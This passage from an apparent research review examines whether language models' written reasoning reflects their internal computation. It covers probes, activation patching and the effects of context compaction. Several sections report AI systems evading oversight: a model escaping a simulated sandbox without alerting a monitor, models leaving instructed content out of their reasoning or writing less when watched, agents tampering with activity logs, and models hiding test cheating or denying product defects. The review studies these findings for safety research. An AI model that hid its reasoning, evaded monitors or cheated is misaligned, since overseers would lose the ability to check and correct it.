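Of these, the process tests are the most relevant to latent reasoning because they look for missing steps rather than missing influences. In one example, a model solved a problem that needed the Chinese remainder theorem, but its written reasoning was muddled and it never clearly stated that it was using the theorem. The model must have done the equivalent work somewhere to reach the answer, but we can't tell from the text how much of it happened in its activations.

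Most of the models tested were fairly monitorable. A monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only actions and final answers, which is the best evidence that a chain of thought can be useful even when it is incomplete. More reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability at the scale OpenAI was then using. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that the gains in monitorability some researchers had seen early in such training depend strongly on the data, especially its diversity and whether it includes instruction-following tasks.

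Developers can also use more computing power to make a model easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it takes more computing power to run. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind its replies helped as well. A model's explanation can be wrong about the mechanism, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one after adding two numbers another way, but a monitor can still learn from such an explanation that a model is cheating.

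According to Duzan and Cooper Stickland, scores across OpenAI's tests are roughly 0.7 to 0.8. For their own implicit cues, they calculate 0.16 for the everyday choices, 0.49 for the ratings, 0.18 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.81 for the code. The tasks differ, which explains part of this gap. Their comparison of the two forms of the same cue is better evidence that an unflagged detail is harder to find.

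### Signs of decline in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this lack of control as reassuring for safety. By September, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra had far more control and was harder to monitor. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that monitorability was weakening, based on pre-release tests of several companies' models (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

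凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. OpenAI's system card gives a somewhat shorter time of half an hour. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. If the necessity argument is right, this is the most important of the results, because it means a model has to write out its reasoning on fewer tasks.

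AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI limits this finding to models under explicit instructions and does not report how often models omit things in ordinary use. Duzan and Cooper Stickland's results suggest that this rate could be high even for models with poor control over their reasoning, since the models they tested left out the implicit cues without trying to hide anything.

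In another test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all runs, and the 45% figure excludes those refusals. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. As models get better at evading monitors that see only actions, developers need the written reasoning more, but it is becoming less informative.

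Some of the decline may be a response to being watched. In 96% of runs of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's agents wrote less when they were told about a monitor, as Astra did in the tests described earlier. What a model writes in a test may therefore not be typical of what it writes elsewhere. However, 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning clearly showed it. It also reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any of the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

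### Training for more informative reasoning

The training method of Bakker and Anwar, which rewards chains of thought that are informative about the output, is one way to try to reverse the decline. For a prompt $x$, the model generates $n$ chains of thought $c_1, \dots, c_n$, each followed by an output $y_i$. The reward for the $i$-th pair is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log \pi(y_i \mid x, c_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(y_i \mid x, c_k)\right],$$

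where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the output and $|y_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, and the bracket comes to $\ln(0.8/0.275) \approx 1.07$. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward is zero, because reading the chain would not have helped anyone predict it.

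The method concentrates on the least informative chains, so the model gains nothing by improving chains that are already clear. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain, since the model could otherwise earn the reward by inventing a private code.

The three models with damaged reasoning recovered to different degrees. One had learned to shorten its reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the training restored 56% of the monitorability the model had lost and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics it restored only 24%, so the paper's description of the overall recovery as "most or all" is too generous. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks without mentioning it in its reasoning. After the training, a monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the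 researchers instead rewarded the model for writing more, its reasoning grew to the same length but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating, so the added length does not explain the improvement.

The third model handled customer support and had learned to deny product defects. After training, the monitor's detection rate rose from 39.5% to 93.1%, but the model also denied defects in only 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%. The programming model's cheating fell from 86% of cases to 27%. Bakker and Anwar distinguish revelation, in which the model does the same thing and writes about it, from replacement, in which it does something else. They found evidence of both, and mostly replacement in the programming case. The drop in misbehaviour is welcome in practice, but the training only partly uncovered reasoning the model had been leaving out.

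It's also unclear how much the training makes the output depend on the written reasoning. For the programming and customer-support models, cutting the reasoning short changed the output more after training than before. On three safety benchmarks it did not, although monitors that read the reasoning became better at predicting whether a reply would be safe. This improvement seems to come partly from the model writing fewer plans that it did not follow.

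The formula gives little reward when the prompt alone determines the model's answer, because the output is then about equally probable after every chain. The method therefore has the least reward available on questions that the model could have answered without writing out its reasoning.

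## Answers and errors present internally before they are written

If a model can answer a question without writing anything, its chain of thought may continue to compare options after its activations contain the answer. Researchers can check for this by decoding the activations at successive points in the reasoning and comparing the result with the text written so far.

### Early answers in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

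Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions that tend to need several steps. The researchers cut each chain of thought off at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

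- A probe predicted it from the activations up to that point.
- Forced answering ended the reasoning there and made the model pick an option at once.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option the model was heading for, or "N/A" if it couldn't tell.

A linear probe on a single token's activations reached only 32% accuracy on R1, where guessing gives about 28%. The probe used instead takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far, with learned weights, and reached 88%. Apparently the model doesn't carry its current answer at every token, so a probe has to find the tokens that hold it.

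On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA, all three began near chance and improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning and took the difference between the rates. A difference near zero means the answer appears in the text about as fast as it forms in the activations.

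| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The probe was trained only on MMLU, so a poor fit to GPQA could explain some of the contrast. But forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same pattern.

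Boppana and colleagues call the gap performative reasoning. In one example, R1 was asked to explain the term "New World Order". It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the same option was over 90% from the first step. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

Part of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question itself and to return "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option. The monitor was therefore bound to lag when the text reviewed the options in order. Later text can also correct an early answer. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that fits Python 2, then switched to the correct one when R1 wrote about how Python 3 differs.

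The researchers tested how often the later text is needed by stopping R1 as soon as the probe was confident enough and taking the probe's answer. On MMLU, a 95% confidence threshold saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. So even on hard questions, much of the text comes after the model has worked out most of what it will get right.

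Passages in which the model backtracks or reconsiders seem mostly genuine, since they were about half as common per step in responses where the probe was confident throughout. But the probe's reading did not consistently shift before or after such passages. It tended to shift first in some conditions and second in others.

### Early signs of error

Activations can also predict that a solution will fail. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's written solution to a competition mathematics problem would end in a wrong answer. They report the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen failed solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen successful one (0.5 for guessing).

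For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, the AUROC was 0.95 on complete solutions. In a smaller sample, it was 0.79 from the first step alone, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on the words in that step. When the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence, its average rating was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. They conclude that models detect their own errors internally and conceal them.

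The probe may instead mostly detect hard problems. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by generating five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems had both kinds, and the wrong solutions got higher error scores, averaging 0.48 compared with 0.28, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the probe would rank a wrong solution above a right one about 65% of the time, far below 95%. The probe does detect something about the particular attempt, but much of its success seems to come from differences between problems. The check compared whole solutions, so it doesn't show whether the first step predicts anything beyond difficulty.

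The claim of concealment depends on the gap between 0.79 and 0.59, which is also uncertain. The first figure comes from 89 solutions and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84. The second comes from a classifier that weighs words by frequency and can't check whether an equation is correct. A competent mathematician reading the same first step might do much better than the classifier.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers:

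- Subtracting the probe's error direction from the activations during generation changed accuracy by somewhere between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 4.
- Choosing the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave 62% accuracy for the 3B model. Choosing at random gave 56% and a majority vote 75%.
- Asking the model to revise every solution cost 3 points. Asking only when the solution really was wrong gained 1 point.
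- Blending in equal parts of the hidden states from a correct solution reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero, because the output became incoherent.

The probe is better at judging problems than attempts, so its weak result when choosing among 12 solutions is to be expected. The researchers conclude from all four failures that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Selection and revision test whether the signal is useful from outside the model, not whether the model itself uses it. The blending experiment broke the model, so it can't show which states mattered. In a variant of that experiment, subtracting the error direction raised a 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. But all of that model's scores are multiples of one fifteenth, so the gain is probably two problems out of 15. It is safer to conclude that these methods could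 not turn the signal into reliable corrections, and that we don't yet know whether the model relies on it at all.

### Why decodable does not mean used

A model uses the information a probe finds in it only if a later layer or token reads that information and changing it would change the output. Suppose a model forms a quick guess internally, then works the problem out in writing and takes its answer from the text. A probe could read the guess throughout, and the guess would match the final answer whenever both were right, even though the answer didn't depend on it.

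*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used probes to predict models' answers before the reasoning began. On one task, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, the probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.96 before any reasoning. Yet replacing the chain of thought with an ellipsis changed 52% of the model's correct answers. The activations leaned towards the answer enough for a probe to detect, but often not enough for the model to give it. This case was an exception, since in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task the ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers.

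To test for use, an experimenter has to change the state. In that study, the probe's direction $w$ was the average state before a "yes" answer minus the average state before a "no". The researchers added a multiple of it to the residual stream at every position after the prompt,

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha w,$$

and compared the effect with that of a random vector of the same length at right angles to $w$. Large random vectors flipped up to about half of the answers, as guessing between two options would, but the probe's direction flipped more.

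This shows, with two reservations, that the direction can affect the answer. The researchers were still adding the vector when the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly rather than through an earlier commitment. A state that affects the answer when amplified may also have little effect at its natural strength. In a reasoning model, the same method could read the answer with some success but rarely change it.

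Steering has worked on some other reasoning models. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions about whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could sometimes read the decision before the model produced any reasoning tokens. Steering along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often then justified the new choice. This wide range suggests that models commit in advance much more firmly in some cases than in others.

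### Moving states from a reasoning run into a direct answer

Activation patching can test whether the states behind a chain of thought contain a solution. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tried it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The procedure was:

1. Let the model solve a problem in writing, and save the hidden state of every token at every layer.
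2. Give it the same problem with the instruction to answer with only the final number.
3. At one layer, replace the state at the last token of this second prompt with the saved state of one reasoning token.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether it gets the right answer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
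| Problems on which at least one patch led to the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The success rate of individual patches is more informative than the striking result in the last row, because each problem allows so many attempts. The researchers patched every reasoning token at about half of the layers, so a chain of 200 tokens in a 32-layer model gives over 3,000 chances to succeed. In Llama, the average success rate of individual patches was 20 to 31%, depending on whether the layer was early, middle or late.

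Although the prompt asked for a bare number, the patch often made Llama start reasoning in writing again. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out a full solution, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a number, hardly better than the 8.7% it scored without any patch. Going by the reported rates, roughly nine-tenths of the successes included some written working when the patch came from the earliest quarter of the reasoning, and two-thirds did when it came from the last quarter.

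This suggests that many of the patches carried over a tendency to work step by step, and that the model then solved the problem in the new text. Patches from early tokens also worked better than those from late ones, and patches from verbs worked about three times as well as those from the numbers in a calculation. One would expect the opposite if the states were storing results. Late tokens do seem to hold some of the answer, since answers given as bare numbers were right 15.3% of the time after a patch from the last quarter and 9.1% after one from the first.

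The paper's title refers to the finding that patches can recover the right answer even when the original reasoning failed. In many of these cases, too, the model solves the problem again after the patch, and this second attempt can succeed even if the first did not contain the solution. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The original solution miscalculated the number of pears as 29. After a patch from the word "find", the model wrote a new solution and got the right total, 490.

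When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still led to the right answer, so the content of the state matters. A stronger control would use a reasoning state from a different problem. If that worked nearly as well, the useful content would be the instruction to reason rather than the solution.

### How far answers depend on states at the reasoning tokens

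The reverse experiment keeps the reasoning text in place and damages the states at its tokens. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, turned this into a score for each layer, the CoT Mediation Index (CMI). They replaced the states at the reasoning tokens with states from a run without reasoning and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell, $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$. They then did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen other tokens, which gave $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$. The index is

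$$\text{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}},$$

and it counts as zero when both falls are tiny. If damaging the reasoning tokens lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and damaging other tokens lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.5.

On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, the index averaged across layers was low for all 11 models, with a maximum of 0.123. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which its developer trained to reason, scored 0.082, while the much larger Phi-4 scored 0.0065 and Qwen3-4B scored zero. The effect was usually confined to a few layers. The researchers describe the near-zero cases as possible bypass, in which the model produces the answer without relying on the written reasoning.

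They also give the main reason for caution, which is that patching at higher layers can have no effect even when the answer came from the text. Attention moves information between positions, so an answer may draw on the reasoning tokens at a low layer and no longer need them higher up.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, observed this kind of transfer in three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used pairs of questions with the same two options but different answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. Patching the token in the reasoning that stated the answer moved the model's preference up to about halfway towards the other answer. This effect faded in the middle layers, and at about the same depth, patching the position just before the final answer began to shift the preference. An average across all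 layers, like the one for the CMI, will therefore understate how much the answer depends on the text.

The experiments behind the CMI have further weaknesses. The dataset supplied the facts and intermediate questions in the reasoning text, so the scores measure how models process supplied reasoning, not whether they rely on their own. There were only 20 questions, and two models have identical entries for every measure, which looks like a copying error. The index was almost always zero on a test of common misconceptions, but those prompts contained only an invitation to think step by step and no actual reasoning. The index is sensibly designed because it includes a control, but these results are too weak to show that models often bypass what they write.

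### Arithmetic worked out in the text

The clearest evidence that text can follow the computation comes from Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They used small systems of equations with randomly chosen variable names and digits, so a model could not recall the answers. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model restates the equations, then writes B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6.

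The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable. Before the reasoning began, the best probes for Qwen2.5-7B could read B in 50.5% of cases and A in 17.9%. During the reasoning, accuracy reached 100% for both, rising a few tokens before the model wrote the value. Across all nine models tested, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters, probes could read the final answer before the reasoning began in at most 26% of cases. Probes never reliably read the value of an equation that the answer did not need.

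These probes are less likely to have missed something than the single-token linear probe that nearly failed on R1, because every problem of a given type has the same layout and each probe can specialise in one position. The researchers also checked the result with activation patching, keeping the text fixed and replacing the states of one equation, four layers at a time, with states from a problem with different numbers.

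In Qwen2.5-7B, changing the internal states at "B = 2 + 3" in the written reasoning affected whether the model wrote B = 5, while changing them at the same equation in the problem statement had almost no effect. The 5 it later wrote in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the states at "B = 5" and not on those at the earlier "B = 2 + 3", so the model was looking up the result it had written, not calculating it again. In some other model families, the problem statement also had a weak influence.

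When the examples in the prompt gave only final answers, Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8% of these sums, compared with nearly 100% when it wrote out its working. Probes could also read the intermediate values more often before the answer began when the model didn't write out its working. They could read B in 69% of cases, compared with 51% with the working, and A in 41%, compared with 18%. A model that is going to write its steps down seems to compute less in advance.

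### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when one compares tasks by how much writing helps. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* allows this comparison within a single model, Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
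| Plausibility of sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer is almost perfectly readable in advance where reasoning adds nothing to accuracy, and least readable where reasoning adds most. Kudo and colleagues offer the same explanation for why their own results differ, noting that a model can judge a sentence about sport from what it knows but has to derive the value of an invented variable. The contrast between MMLU and GPQA in R1 also fits this pattern.

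Neither kind of task gives the disruption hypothesis much support. If an answer was readable before any reasoning, the model can probably derive it again from the question, and a faithful rewording of the arithmetic would keep the values that the model uses in later steps. For the hypothesis to hold, the model would have to work out a result while writing, leave it out of the text, and be unable to recover it easily.

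However, difficulty depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, probes could read the full DeepSeek-R1's answers early in its reasoning, but a 1.5-billion-parameter version's answers mostly in the second half. Models can also do some arithmetic without writing it out: DeepSeek V3 solved most of a set of similar equations with only filler tokens in place of written steps. Kudo and colleagues' largest model had 34 billion parameters, and a current frontier model might well compute the answer to their sums before writing the first step.

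## The claim that changing earlier context disrupts unwritten reasoning

When a conversation with a chatbot or coding assistant grows too long, the software often replaces most of it with a summary, a step known as compaction. According to the disruption hypothesis, the model could then do worse even if a reader finds nothing important missing from the summary, because it had unwritten results from the original text that it can't get from the summary.

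### Who has made the claim

The fullest statement of this claim is a proposal on the forum LessWrong, *context modification as a negative alignment tax*. A transformer keeps no hidden state between turns beyond what it can compute from the visible text. The author therefore argues that any pattern of reasoning that developed over 20 turns is "scaffolded" on those turns, and that removing or altering them should break it. The author also thinks that even a small early change could have larger and larger effects as the context grows.

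The author wants to use this effect in training. Between turns, the software would either change a memory block or warn the model that it will remove old messages in a few turns, so the model would have to write down whatever it still needed. Fine-tuning on successful runs should then favour written reasoning, because unwritten reasoning would be less likely to survive. The author has not run this experiment and expects the fine-tuning they can afford to have small effects.

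The proposal cites Anthropic's hint experiment as evidence of unwritten reasoning, but a hint can influence a model that doesn't mention it without any unwritten reasoning steps. The experiment also doesn't show what editing the context would do. The argument from architecture can also support the opposite conclusion. If a model has only the text at each turn and still continues the same line of reasoning, it can evidently rebuild that reasoning from the text.

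*The most hated part of Claude Code is compaction. But why?*, a blog post about Anthropic's coding assistant, similarly claims that compaction "changes the latent state the agent is in". It describes agents that make unverified assumptions about earlier work, drift from agreed plans and repeat things they have already tried. The post reports no test of the claim, and all of these problems could occur simply because the summary left something out.

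In April 2026, users of the social network X discussed whether compaction resets a model's thinking. One wrote that wiping the KV cache would be a significant reset if the cache stores thought processes, because the model would then be reading every word for the first time. Another guessed that dropping the oldest text would leave most of the recent states largely unchanged. A third tried it on small Qwen models and found that the keys hardly changed after correcting for position, though text generated from the reused states soon became repetitive.

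Clearing the cache cannot cause the reset by itself, because recomputing the same text gives the same states. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* documentation, the model retains nothing between requests, and Claude Code re-sends the full context each time. Losing the cache makes the next reply slower and more expensive. Compaction matters because it changes the text from which the states are computed.

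*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest version of the opposing view, that only the text carries anything from one step to the next. It compares the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who solves a problem by adding one word to a whiteboard before each reset. The person need not write down every calculation, but after a reset they can use only what is on the board or what they can work out from it again.

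This is correct as long as the cached states match the current text. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise each block of their reasoning. The software then deletes the block but keeps the summary's cached states. The model computed those states while it could still attend to the block, so they can contain information that the summary omits, which the paper calls a dual information stream. Accuracy fell when the states were recomputed without the block. The two papers are compatible, because a model can recompute everything in a cache from the text that produced it, but some of that text may have since been deleted.

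### Five premises

For the disruption hypothesis to be true, five things have to hold.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. Later tokens can read unwritten results. | The results form only in the top layer, where no later token can reach them. |
| 2. Models store useful results there. | The states at earlier tokens hold nothing useful beyond what the words state. |
| 3. Later output depends on those results. | An experimenter replaces a stored result with a different one, leaves the text alone, and the output stays the same. |
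| 4. An edit alters them. | The same results are still in the states after the edit. |
| 5. The model does not rebuild what it needs from the edited text. | With its states recomputed from the edited text, the model does as well as before. |

The architecture lets later tokens use anything computed at earlier ones below the top layer, but how much models store there is less clear. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes pre-caching, where a model computes something at one token that is useful only for later ones, from breadcrumbs, where whatever helps predict the next token also happens to help later. GPT-2 did much less pre-caching than a synthetic task had shown to be possible, but larger models did more. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that the features in Gemma 2 that contributed most to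 predicting tokens further ahead were mainly those learned for predicting the next one.

The disruption hypothesis doesn't require pre-caching. A result the model computed to choose the next word can still be useful a hundred words later, and an edit can disturb it as easily as a pre-cached result. It may be more likely to appear in the text, though, since it helped determine that text.

Activation patching can test the third premise. The transplants into DeepSeek V3's filler tokens showed that stored results can affect an answer but usually don't determine it.

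A paraphrase could slightly shift the numbers in every later state and leave a stored result intact, so it is easy to overestimate how much an edit alters. *KVEraser* (2026) describes every state after a deleted span as contaminated, which is true of the numbers in those states but not necessarily of the results stored in them. The similarity scores that Yang and colleagues measured after edits show how far the vectors moved, but not whether any result was lost.

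The last premise is the hardest to establish. The model originally derived the result from the text, using weights that an edit doesn't change. If the edited text means the same as before, it still implies the result, so there has to be some reason why the model would fail to derive it again. There are a few possible reasons:

- The edit may change the order of the text. If a clue moves from before a word to after it, the states at that word no longer reflect the clue.
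- The new wording may take more steps to process. If "7" becomes "three less than ten", the result may form too high in the stack for later tokens to use it.
- The edit may remove something that the result depended on. The LessWrong proposal relies on this when it argues that a model can't reliably re-derive unfaithful reasoning from its summary, because the summary leaves out the real grounds.

An experimenter also has to rule out every way the model might recover the result. It could derive the result while processing the edited text, work it out at a later token, or write it down. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that models often repeat the content of a removed sentence later in their reasoning. The researchers had to resample the text repeatedly to keep the content out, and they measure its resilience by the number of attempts needed. Even if the tested model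 clearly fails to recover the result, a stronger one might be able to derive it.

### Three kinds of damage

Suppose a problem asks how many nuts a shop has left if it starts with 12 bags of 7 nuts and customers eat 9. The answer is $12 \times 7 - 9 = 75$. An edit could make a model get this wrong in three ways.

Changing the context can remove information needed to solve the problem. If the software deletes the sentence about the customers, nobody can solve the problem, so the model's failure is not evidence about unwritten reasoning. The third reason in the list above is also a case of lost information when the remaining text no longer implies the result.

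Changing the context can also change what the model computes, even if the text still contains all the information. If the problem gives the number of nuts per bag only in its last sentence, the states at "12 bags" can't contain the product, 84. The model has to multiply later, with fewer tokens left before the answer, and may do it less reliably. Only this kind of damage supports the disruption hypothesis.

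Finally, the remaining text may no longer fit after an edit. Someone might change the 7 to an 8 but leave a later sentence that says "that makes 84 nuts". A model that answers 75 has then followed one of two conflicting statements. Such conflicts can do a lot of harm. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that when models had to retrieve a number from a long text, adding a statement with a rival number multiplied the drop in the right answer's log-probability by 9 to 110. A remaining sentence can also fit badly without contradicting anything, for example if it begins with "therefore" but the reasons for it have been removed.

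Compaction can cause all three kinds of damage at once. A drop in quality afterwards is therefore weak evidence for any one of them.

### Changing the text and the states separately

An experimenter can change the text or the states without changing the other to find out which matters. Suppose the model must answer the nut problem with only a number, and it computes the 84 in its states just after "12 bags of 7 nuts" without writing it. If the 7 becomes an 8, the right answer becomes $96 - 9 = 87$.

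| | Later cached states kept | Later cached states recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Text kept** (bags of 7) | 75 on every view | 75 on every view |
| **Text changed** (bags of 8) | 87 if the answer comes from the numbers in the text; 75 if it comes from the stored 84 | 87 if the model can work out 96 from the new text; often a wrong answer if it can't |

If the text and the states are both kept, the model is answering the original question. If the software discards the states and processes the same text again, the model computes the same 84 and gives the same answer. Everyone should predict this result, including supporters of the disruption hypothesis.

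When the text changes but the later states stay, the numbers in the text and the stored result lead to different answers. The software computes new states for the 8 but keeps the old states for everything after it, which still contain the 84. A model that recalculates from the numbers answers 87, and one that relies on the stored result answers 75. The model might also give a number that fits neither version, because the mixture of old and new states has disrupted the calculation. The test needs new states for the 8 because, with the old states for the 7, the model would have no access to the change and could answer 75 by either method.

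Li ran an experiment of this kind with a rule that a customer can cancel an order only while it is pending. After Li changed the order's status, the models mostly followed the old states when they had to answer immediately, but one that could reason in writing before answering used the new status.

If the text changes and the software recomputes all the later states, no trace of the 84 remains, and the model must do as well as if the problem had been about bags of 8 from the start. This rules out the simplest version of the disruption hypothesis, that the interruption itself harms the model's reasoning. After full recomputation, an edit can do harm only if the new text is harder for the model to work from than the old text.

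Changing a 7 to an 8 hardly makes the problem harder, so it is a good test of whether the answer depends on stored results but a poor test of whether the model can rebuild them. Rewording the problem tests this better. If the text becomes "a dozen bags, each containing 7 nuts", the right answer is still 75. The disruption hypothesis predicts more errors than with the original wording, while the view that only the meaning of the text matters predicts no change.

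The two cells in each row of the table have the same text, so comparing them isolates the effect of the states. Kontonis and colleagues made this comparison for the bottom row when they kept a summary's words and recomputed its states. Comparing the two cells in the right-hand column isolates the effect of the text. Ordinary compaction, which recomputes the states from the summary, changes only the text.

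### Rival explanations and how to control for them

The model may have needed information stated explicitly in the deleted text. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case. On 26 March 2026, the company changed Claude Code to clear the model's older written reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code then kept clearing this reasoning at every turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, two days before the exchange on X began.

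The bug removed the assistant's written reasons for what it was doing, which is enough to explain the forgetfulness. A user might have blamed the loss of cached states instead, because the bug also caused the service to miss its cache repeatedly. An experimenter can test between these explanations by putting the removed statements back in different words. If performance recovers, the model needed the information and not the original states.

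When an experiment deletes a passage but keeps the old states, those states can carry information stated in the passage as well as unwritten results. An improvement from keeping the states is therefore evidence of unwritten reasoning only if the deleted passage did not state the useful information.

A model may do badly after an edit because the edited passage is unlike anything it would have written itself. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy if not. To make an on-policy edit, they sample many continuations of the preceding text from the model and choose one with the intended meaning. In their tests, off-policy sentences affected the model's decisions much less than on-policy ones, apparently because the model often ignored or overrode them. Unnatural edits can therefore also make written reasoning look less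 important than it is. Users write the prompts, so the equivalent control for a prompt is a natural rewording.

Deleting a passage shifts the position of the text after it, bringing it closer to the text before. One way to preserve the distance is to leave the passage in place but mask it so that the model can't attend to it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) used this kind of masking, found that performance still fell, and concluded that length alone does harm.

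Liu found a problem with this method. In a small model's retrieval test at 32,000 tokens, masking neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. Masking leaves a long gap in the positions, which is itself unfamiliar input. Real, neutral text of the same length, left visible, is a better control; long runs of whitespace also hurt performance. Liu's main tests used retrieval and models of at most 3 billion parameters, so length alone could still matter in harder reasoning.

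**A shorter text gives the model fewer tokens at which to do unwritten work.** Meaningless filler can improve answers, so deleting a passage could make them worse regardless of what the passage said. Replacing the passage with filler of the same length also controls for this, but it restores both the distance and the room for computation. An experimenter can separate the two by stopping the filler from attending to the question, as Baherwani and colleagues did. The filler then preserves the distance, but the model can't use it to work on the problem.

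All of these comparisons also need a control run in which the software discards the cached states and recomputes them from the unchanged text. Accuracy should not change. If it does, the software may have a fault, such as dropping hidden reasoning from the transcript or splitting the same text into different tokens. Rounding can still change the wording of individual replies, and a reply that changes after an edit is not necessarily worse, so the experimenter has to compare accuracy over many runs.

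## Keeping the text but recomputing the internal states

Recomputing the cached states reveals nothing if the text is unchanged, but it is informative after part of the text is deleted. The remaining words can then have either their old states, which the model computed while it could attend to the deleted passage, or new states computed without it. If the model does better with the old states, they contain something useful that the remaining words do not convey.

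### How MEMENTO works

Kontonis and colleagues, at Microsoft, released MEMENTO in April 2026 as a way to save memory. It trains a model to reason in blocks and summarise each one, as follows:

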